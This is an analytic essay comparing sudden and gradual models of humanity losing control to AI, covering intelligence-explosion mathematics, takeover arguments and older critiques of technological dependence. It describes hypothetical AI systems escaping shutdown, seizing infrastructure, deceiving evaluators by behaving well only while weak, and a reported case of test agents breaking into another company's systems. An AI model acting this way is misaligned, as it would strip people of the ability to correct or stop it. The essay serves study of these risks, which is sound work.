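# Sudden or gradual: two models of how people could lose control to AI

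## The two models and what separates them

People would lose control to AI if they could no longer direct AI systems, or the societies that come to depend on them, and could not regain that ability. Researchers describe two ways this could happen. In the abrupt model, a very capable AI arrives and people lose control within a short period. In the gradual model, they lose it by handing over work, judgement and influence to machines in many small steps.

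In one possible version of the abrupt model, a company uses an AI system to improve AI. Within months the system is far better than any person at research, planning and persuasion. It passes its safety tests, although its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Then, over a single week, copies of it turn up in data centres on three continents, and operators lose access to power grids and payment networks. By the time governments agree on what has happened, they can no longer shut the system down.

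In the gradual model, people lose control through many small steps, and no one can name the day it happened. A hospital, for example, might let an AI system choose treatments because it chooses better than the doctors do. Banks do the same with loans, newspapers with front pages, and ministries with budgets. Each step is sensible, and most people get richer. Thirty years later, elections still take place, but a new government that wants to change course can't, because nobody in the ministries can do the work without AI, the firms that pay most of the tax employ almost no one, and voters form their opinions in conversation with the same systems.

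### Four terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff may be fast or slow, and progress may be smooth or come in jumps, depending largely on how much AI research speeds up once AI does it.

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues outcomes that people do not want. Which people count depends on the context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole. Institutions can also be misaligned, such as a company that has stopped serving anyone's interests. Misalignment differs from loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose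 AI* that people may keep control of a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014, and the abrupt model usually relies on the idea. A catastrophe does not require such an advantage, though. An AI that wrecked civilization and destroyed itself in the process would never have held one.

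### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), reserves the term existential catastrophe for "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. A series of setbacks that only add up to something terrible does not qualify. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes this passage as an explicit statement of the conventional view and sets an alternative beside it:

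- **Decisive risk** is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or to an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.
- **Accumulative risk** comes from a build-up of smaller, less severe disruptions, which gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

Her standard example of decisive risk is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence with the single goal of making paperclips. It needs resources, and it needs people not to turn it off, so it takes over factories and power grids and removes the people. Each gain in computing power makes the next gain easier, and nothing counteracts this growth. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems do local damage in different parts of society. The damage spreads along particular connections between those parts, and society partly recovers along the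 way but is weaker at each new shock.

Accumulative risk is close to the gradual model, but it ends in a quick collapse, whereas nothing ever collapses in the story of the hospital and the ministries.

Read literally, Ord's wording excludes the gradual model from existential catastrophe, since that model has no decisive event. A defender of Ord could reply that there must be some last moment at which people could still have recovered, even if nobody could have spotted it at the time. That seems right, but it changes the meaning of "decisive" from how fast the loss happened to whether people can undo it.

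### Four questions inside "sudden" and "gradual"

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is hard to follow because "sudden" and "gradual" can each answer any of four questions:

- How fast does AI ability grow?
- How fast do people lose control?
- Is one AI system responsible, or are many?
- Do people notice while they can still act?

The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. For example, fast growth does not have to lead to a fast takeover by one system that surprises everyone. The table below covers only the first two questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

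| | People lose control quickly | People lose control slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI ability grows quickly** | A paperclip maximizer becomes superintelligent and seizes factories and power grids | Obedient systems pass human ability within months, and over decades people hand them one decision after another |
| **AI ability grows slowly** | Amid steady progress, one project builds up a secret lead and uses it to overcome everyone else | Firms, media and governments need human work and judgement a little less each year |

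In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that steady AI progress could still end in a sudden takeover. He accepts his opponents' premise that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, without any sudden leap. He then argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between three years and about four months.

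In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project can use all published innovations plus its own secret ones. The project with the largest store of secret innovations is therefore ahead of each rival, even if the rivals together invent far more. So the usual objection, that no project can out-invent the rest of the world combined, doesn't apply in this model. Kokotajlo thinks there is at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world.

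This is an argument by analogy, as Kokotajlo says, and its weak point is secrecy. He assumes that leaks and spying will not accelerate along with everything else, and admits he is not very confident of this. The historical evidence is mixed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb, but England tried to keep its early industrial techniques at home and failed. Kokotajlo answers that a whole economy leaks more than an AI project does. That is plausible and enough to show that the combination is possible, but the 30% figure is much shakier.

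Fast growth with a slow loss of control requires less argument. It needs only superintelligent systems that follow instructions and people who find it convenient to keep giving them more to do. A scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch comes fairly close to this. Several systems become superintelligent within months, and for a year people enjoy free housing and food. By the second year, people depend entirely on a machine economy that they can no longer oppose. However, two years is slow only compared with the few months the systems took to become superintelligent.

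When both processes are slow, the result is what Jan Kulveit and co-authors called gradual disempowerment in 2025. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes their description of its end point, at which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

The number of systems involved also varies independently of speed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, which matches the stereotype. But many agents can also cause a sudden loss. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives the example of many AI systems that compete automatically for resources and drain energy supplies or financial markets before people can step in. This counts as accidental, like slow overdependence on AI, because no system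 sets out to defeat anyone, while a takeover by a power-seeking AI counts as adversarial. The paper recommends something like circuit breakers for accidents and escalating countermeasures for adversaries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies accident analysis from engineering, also treats the speed of the loss as separate from intent and from whether AI systems actively resist control.

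People do not always notice fast events as they happen. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that it had realised this only afterwards. The incident was fast, but people recovered from it, so it was not a full loss of control. Conversely, everyone might see a slow loss of control coming and still fail to stop it, because any firm or state that held back would fall behind the others.

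### Losing control while staying alive and prosperous

Loss of control is obvious if a machine has killed everyone. The gradual model needs a definition of it, because in many versions people remain numerous, healthy and rich. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call this outcome permanent human disempowerment. Humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of restoring it, though people may survive and prosper materially.

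Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control comes in levels. A passenger in a driverless taxi has given up the steering but still picks the destination, and has lost nothing important. In permanent disempowerment, by contrast, people still get most of the everyday things they want but can no longer set or change their society's goals. On this account, people could lose control through disruption alone, without AI gaining it.

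Chin and colleagues also conclude that people can lose some control to AI that is far from superintelligent, and that such losses have long existed. This is probably true, but it creates a problem for the gradual model, because the claim that AI will cause more loss of control is not very alarming if somebody is always losing some control over something.

Reversibility is what makes the claim a serious one. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation by itself is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They separate two quantities. One, $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much meaningful influence people have at time $t$. The other is

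$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(\text{no permanent loss of agency} \mid F),$$

the probability that people keep or regain their influence, given some hazardous AI process $F$. Neither has an agreed method of measurement, but the distinction is useful. A country that runs almost entirely on AI and could go back next year has a low $H$ and a high $Q$. A country whose leaders still make every major decision, while the last people able to work without the machines retire, has a high $H$ and perhaps a low $Q$. The second country is in more danger, although a count of decisions made by machines would rank it as the safer of the two.

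Sources differ on how strictly to define loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report*, people have lost control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, requires only that there be no clear path to regaining control, and explicitly includes cases where people cede it passively. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found similar variety in the literature and proposed three grades. As Uuk and colleagues summarise them, a deviation does little damage and is easy to interrupt; a bounded loss does great damage, but people can still end it; and a strict loss, the kind both models describe, is severe and persistent.

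### What evidence can show about an event that has not happened

Nobody has observed a strict loss of control of either kind, so all the evidence is indirect. The *Singapore Consensus* calls its assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step in a chain is not evidence for the next. In the gradual case, the steps are that machines receive authority, human agency erodes, the means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent.

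Theory can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for example that AI progress will explode if each improvement makes the next one easy enough, but not that the assumptions are true. Historical cases and trends show how often technology and power have changed in sudden jumps, but in every past case it was humans who gained the power. Controlled experiments on people are the best way to establish that using AI causes some change in judgement. They usually last for hours or weeks, though, so extending their results to a whole society over decades is guesswork. Observation of real use shows what people hand over to AI but rarely whether they could take it back, which matters most. Surveys measure what people expect and notice, and people can be wrong about both.

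Experiments on AI systems have received the closest scrutiny. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that might enable a takeover, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three raters judged whether each study's test measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and gave results that would carry over to real use. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. No study did well on carrying over to real use. For the most dangerous properties, that may never change, because a fully realistic test would itself be irresponsible.

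This verdict covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it is already out of date. It also leaves out passive loss of control, as does the main discussion in the *International AI Safety Report*. Laboratory results of this sort are therefore relevant to the abrupt model, or at least to takeovers by power-seeking AI, but provide almost no evidence about the gradual one.

The *Singapore Consensus* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence may mean neglecting the risk. In a sudden takeover, the first clear evidence might come too late for anyone to use. In a gradual loss of control, evidence would build up for decades, but it would mostly show how much control people had handed over, and they might not have proof that they couldn't take it back until they tried.

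## Theory: why superintelligence might arrive abruptly

In the abrupt model, takeoff is fast, and the resulting system is both able and inclined to take control. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make,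 provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Even if each machine can build a better one, it doesn't follow that progress speeds up. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, all of them together add up to only twice the first. Most later work on the subject tries to fill this gap in the argument.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes an early toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The model assumes that computing speed doubles in two years, and that the researchers responsible are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of four years.

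The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" for the point at which machine intelligence overtakes ours. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He compared this to evolution, where animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, but people can try things out in their heads first, which is far quicker. Vinge also allowed for a slower change. In the notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he described a soft takeoff, which would last years and might leave people arguing about when it began and ended.

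Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treated the problem as one of investment, asking how much intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to make itself smarter. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he drew on human evolution, in which brains roughly tripled in size and ability grew enormously, with no sign of sharply diminishing returns. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only a species that had benefited from bigger brains would be around to ask the question, a problem Yudkowsky himself discusses.

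In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the same idea as a ratio. A system's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. Beyond a certain point the system supplies most of it, and the effort and skill applied then grow with the system's ability. Whether that leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the system becomes harder to improve.

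### Hanson and Christiano expect smoother growth

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008. Both thought AI could make growth much faster, but they disagreed mainly about how concentrated that growth would be. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from below human ability to far above it before anyone else caught up. Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which spread through trade, copying and leaks. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster without any single farm or factory taking over the world. He expected AI to speed up growth across the whole economy in the same way, through many systems with many owners.

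Yudkowsky answered that AI projects would find it hard to trade parts of their systems with one another, and that a few insights could matter more than many small gains. He pointed out that the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's is modest, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Each has since proved partly right. The leading systems need huge amounts of data and hardware, and several companies are close together at the front, which is closer to Hanson's picture. But a single general method has replaced many specialised ones, as Yudkowsky expected.

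The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a different argument for smoothness in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at a task, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. With many competitors looking for easy gains, few large ones will be left. He considers the jump from chimpanzees to humans a poor guide because evolution was not trying to produce a species that builds technology, while AI companies are trying very hard to produce useful AI. Christiano predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. People call this a slow takeoff, although it would be much faster than current growth, which takes more than 20 years to double output.

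A smooth curve can therefore still be very steep. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI would not stay near human level for long, since nothing about human ability marks a natural ceiling. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to an AI is easier than enlarging the human brain, whose size is limited by the birth canal. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

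Go is an unusual case, though. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, a critic objected that in chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, AI systems took much longer to go from doing the task at all to outdoing everyone. A defender of the essay conceded that its wording was hyperbolic. The critic, who also takes the danger seriously, thought that a period of about three years with AI systems near human level would make a takeover roughly a third as likely, because people could put those systems to work on safety.

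### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces progress, and several groups have now applied it to AI. In the version used by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, $A$ stands for the quality of AI software and $E$ for the amount of research labour. The proportional growth rate of $A$ is

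$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As long as people do the research, $E$ grows only as fast as companies can hire.

After full automation, the software does the research. If it becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. The ratio of the two exponents, $r=\lambda/\beta$, is the returns to research effort. If $r$ is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If $r$ equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if $r$ is below 1, it falls.

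Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields to get $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$. Each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{-0.39}$, or about 0.76, times as long as the one before. The table compares this with a case in which ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce can compensate. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

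| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | about 12 days |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.15 | about 16 months |

In the first case, nine doublings take about 17 months and make the software 512 times better. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so work that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

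If the equation held forever, infinitely many doublings, including the first, would fit into about 19 months. That is about 4.2 times as long as the first doubling takes, because $1+0.76+0.76^2+\dots \approx 4.2$. This cannot literally happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, chips can only run so fast, and $r$ must fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than doubling in 12 days. Ord points out that the equation could still fit well over a short time and a very large range of ability before it broke down, much as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run out of food.

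The $\lambda$ of 1.40 looks odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If $\lambda$ is capped at 1 and $r$ stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, which doesn't change the argument much.

The model leaves out the jump in labour when research is automated, which could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) per day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands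 of people. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current systems do, and 20 million researchers would certainly get in one another's way.

### Estimates of r

The central estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 compared past progress in three subfields of AI with growth in the number of researchers. They found values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9, but with wide 90% intervals: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third subfield. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Ege Erdil and co-authors had earlier estimated $r$ at 0.83 for computer chess.

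These estimates may also be biased, though not all in the same direction. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to better and more plentiful hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured the number of researchers by counting paper authors, which could bias the result in either direction.

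Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring software quality with a single number. The standard model does this, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, research would be held up by the tasks that people still had to do, and if only capability improved, a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

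Efficiency and capability each have their own $r$. For efficiency, Tadepalli takes the rate of decline in the computing power AI needs for a given result, divides it by the growth rate of research staff, and gets 1.07. For capability, he gets 3.45, using measurements by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of the length of task (in human working time) that AI completes in half of its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth to software. He also assumes that AI research tasks have the same spread of lengths as the 96 tasks in METR's tests, so I trust the 3.45 less than the 1.07.

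Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in another 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The result about efficiency is more robust, since efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. Better measurements of the rate of efficiency progress would therefore be more useful than any other data on the question.

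### What could slow the loop down

The estimates of $r$ already include the diminishing returns seen so far. Chan and colleagues list four more possible limits: computing power, data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time.

Computing power may be the most serious limit. Researchers need it to run the experiments that test their ideas, and if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small tests predict large-scale results well in some cases but not in others. Both the 17-month calculation and Tadepalli's 49% leave this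 limit out, so if it is real, an explosion is less likely than they suggest.

Data seems less of a problem for AI research than for most other fields. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. But in mathematics and programming, AI systems can now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. The same is true of much AI research, where a system can make a change and see whether it helped, while in biology it has to wait for cells to grow. An explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at software and ordinary at much else.

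In Tadepalli's model, how much the tasks that resist automation limit research speed depends heavily on whether extra work on other tasks can make up for them. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and has unlimited computing power. If no substitution is possible, research can go at most ten times as fast as with people alone, since all the people can move to the remaining tenth. With Tadepalli's central assumption about substitution, the limit is about 370 times. No one has good data on which tasks will resist automation longest. Tom Davidson and co-authors found in 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but this shows only that an explosion is possible.

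Theorists have studied slow processes most carefully. A large training run can take three months or more, and a better AI can't help to build its successor until its own training is finished. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period, so growth never becomes infinite, however much each trip adds. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would take two years in total, but with trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

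Ord thinks growth would more likely speed up as machines replace people in the loop, settle at a much faster steady rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### How much warning there would be

In the basic equation, progress is smooth and the explosion has an exact date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replaced the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as the software gets better. They asked how soon an observer could tell such an explosion from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. The table uses the same exponents as Chan and colleagues. "Time left" is the average time until growth becomes infinite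 in the model.

| Effect of each improvement on $A$ | Improvements needed to tell | Average time needed | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer gets much better warning if progress comes in small steps. If it comes in large ones, the observer has too few improvements to judge from until the explosion is nearly over. Real observers would do worse with the same record, because the hypothetical observer sees every improvement immediately and knows both the starting rate and the exact form that acceleration would take. But real observers could also use other evidence, such as what the systems are doing.

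Li and colleagues also calculated that, if each improvement doubles the software, a response that takes twelve months must begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready in time. Their calculation starts at full automation with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on these numbers, waiting until then would be too late to have that chance. The numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts, and a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect removes the singularity, as it does in Ord's analysis. With a three-month delay, growth stays finite, but the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every six months.

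Measuring $r$ more precisely would help, but Ord argues that it couldn't show whether growth is heading for a singularity. That depends on the whole future course of the loop, and measurements cover only part of it. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look alarming, but it is compatible with growth that never becomes infinite.

### The case that nothing of the kind has happened

Sceptics reply that this mathematics describes something nobody has seen. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, notes that sixty years after Good's paper there was still no example of sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Attempts produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and people produced every major new design. Progress followed smooth trends and cost more each year. Spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025,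 while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

Some of this evidence is weak. Scores on MMLU can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as systems approach the top. El Louadi calculated the smooth line of progress in his chart from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law, not from measured results, so it couldn't have shown an acceleration even if there had been one. The claim that people do all the important work is also less credible now that AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it.

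His main point still stands, however. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, agree that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one, although they think newer systems are probably getting close. In their model, the loop closes only when AI does most of the research, so the sixty years in which people did it are a weak test of whether an explosion can happen, and the next few years will be a better one.

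### From fast progress to takeover

The argument that people would lose control also depends on what the resulting system would do, because even a very fast explosion would not by itself take control away from anyone. MIRI begins with the kind of AI that companies want to sell, which can finish long and difficult tasks. Such a system has to keep finding ways around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, since it will change any plan but always plays to win.

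MIRI then argues that the system would probably have the wrong goals. Developers train an AI by rewarding behaviour, and they can't directly choose or check what it ends up pursuing. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who like sugar and fat. The third step in the argument is that some goals, called instrumental goals, are useful for achieving almost any other goal. Like the paperclip maximizer, a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to seize resources, prevent a shutdown and stop people from changing its goal, even if it had no hatred or survival instinct.

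The second step is the most disputed. El Louadi observes that current models flatter their users, which looks more like too much deference than ambition. But the flattery is also an example of training that produced something developers didn't intend.

Faster progress makes the next step, a decisive strategic advantage, more likely because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in software quality. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. If progress has been ten times as fast for those three months, it is about 100 times as good. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a sufficiently superhuman system would probably give its holder a decisive advantage over all other actors.

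But software that is 100 times better does not make its owner 100 times more powerful. Chan and colleagues note that new technology also needs physical experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval, and that rivals may copy or steal what they need. An AI might also become superhuman at hacking long before it could run a factory. Kokotajlo's argument about secret innovations shows that a modest lead can sometimes be enough, but it doesn't remove these obstacles. The step from better software to greater power is probably where the abrupt model depends most on guesswork.

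Meanwhile, people would find the systems harder to supervise. As people do less of the research, they would lose the practice they need to spot mistakes, and one misaligned system could tamper with the training of all its successors. AI could also speed up safety research. In Li and colleagues' model, giving safety research a constant share of the automated workforce delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Whether safety research keeps up depends mostly on how fast its own problems get harder, which nobody has measured.

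The last step in the argument is that developers may not get a second try. They normally make technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it, but the first serious failure of a system strong enough to take over could leave them unable to fix it. Methods tested on weaker systems therefore have to work the first time on a stronger one. MIRI calls this the first critical try.

Commenters on *The Problem* disputed whether gradual progress would remove this difficulty. A defender of MIRI's view compared AI to a dragon being raised in a city. Whether it grows up in a day or a decade, at some point it will be able to burn the city down, and everything its keepers know about it will come from when it was small. The critic replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions before and after that point will always differ, but what matters is whether the differences make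 the earlier methods fail. Christiano similarly accepts that there is a critical try, but says it doesn't follow that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures.

The critic seems right that the dragon story doesn't show that failure is likely. The story is much more worrying if the AI is already working against its developers, because a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to win would pass the same tests as a safe one. Slow progress would then give people more time to study the system, but its good behaviour during that time would be very weak evidence that it is safe.

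## Theory: the older critique of technology and media as a form of subjection

The gradual model is much older than AI. Since the 1860s, writers have argued that people are slowly becoming subject to their machines, and most of them thought the process was well under way in their own time. Their argument did not depend on superintelligence, and several of them were writing about machines that could not think.

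### Butler and Forster on dependence

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. "Darwin Among the Machines", reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, applies the theory of evolution to machinery. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. The machines become more powerful and self-regulating, while more and more people spend their lives tending them. Butler thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He did not expect the machines to be cruel, since they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them, and he thought people would probably be better off than before.

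Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If that was impossible, he wrote, it proved that people were already slaves and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". The letter is partly a joke, and this step is a trick. People couldn't give up farming either, but that doesn't make them slaves to it. Two years later he took nearly the opposite view in the same newspaper. He now argued that tools are extra limbs people add to their bodies, and that a person with tools is simply a more capable animal. Much of the later dispute is about which of these two descriptions fits.

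Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagined the end of the process. People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation by screen. Nobody has conquered them. A Central Committee is nominally in charge, but it mostly announces changes that people are already prepared to accept. The better people know their own duties on the Machine, the less they understand their neighbours', and nobody has understood the whole since its designers died. People also lower their standards as the Machine gets worse. When the music develops gasping sounds and the bathwater starts to stink, they complain bitterly, then get used to the defects and forget them.

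At one point the Committee abolishes respirators, which people need to visit the surface. Few people object, because few ever went. Daily life hardly changes, but people have lost a way out. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, $H_{\text{agency}}$ stays about the same that day while $Q_{\text{agency}}$ falls. Later the Machine breaks down, as does the apparatus that repairs it, and the civilization dies.

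That sudden ending makes the story closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk than to the purely gradual model. But preventing the final breakdown would have left everyone just as dependent. Kuno, the one character who sees what is happening, admits that his only remedy is to keep telling people he has seen the hills above them.

### Ellul and Mumford on systems without a ruler

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean any rational method for getting the most efficient result, including management, propaganda and opinion polling as well as machines. Techniques depend on one another, and each new one creates problems that call for more. Once a society judges its options by efficiency, people have little real choice among them, because the decision becomes a matter of calculation. In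 *Autonomous Technology*, which discusses Ellul at length, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) quotes him as calling the human being "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques", a job Ellul said a machine could also do.

In Ellul's account, nobody is in command of the process, and understanding it doesn't free anyone from it. He therefore had little remedy to offer. Winner describes the remedy as a call to the defiant, free individual, and finds it trivial compared with the size of the problem.

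The American critic Lewis Mumford thought that people's subjection to technology began more than 5,000 years ago. Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, distinguished small-scale technology, which a farmer or craftsman directs, from large, centrally controlled systems. The first large systems consisted of people, as early kings organised workers, soldiers and officials into specialised, replaceable parts and used them to build on a scale no village could have managed. Mumford (1970), in *The Myth of the Machine*, called such an organisation a megamachine.

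The ancient megamachines were vulnerable because their human parts could disobey, and if one link in the chain of command failed, the whole system broke down. Mumford argued that automation removes this weakness, because a machine has no purposes of its own that might conflict with the system's. This argument has held up unusually well, and it resembles the more recent claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. His view that computers could only follow programs and never invent new ones has held up less well, since AI systems now write programs every day.

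Mumford also explained that people put up with it because modern systems offer them a "magnificent bribe". Everyone gets a share of the food, transport, medical care and entertainment, on condition that they ask for nothing the system doesn't provide and take everything it offers. No king gives the orders any more, and even the managers and scientists are caught in the system they run.

His remedy was to cut the system back until it left room for human alternatives. He wanted cities built for walking, for example, and skilled work that mass production can't do. *Prophet of Techno-Servitude*, an essay in Dissident Voice, interprets his final position more starkly, as resistance and withdrawal. Winner objected that the world that supported small-scale crafts has vanished, and that reviving a few of them would make only cosmetic changes at the margins of the existing system.

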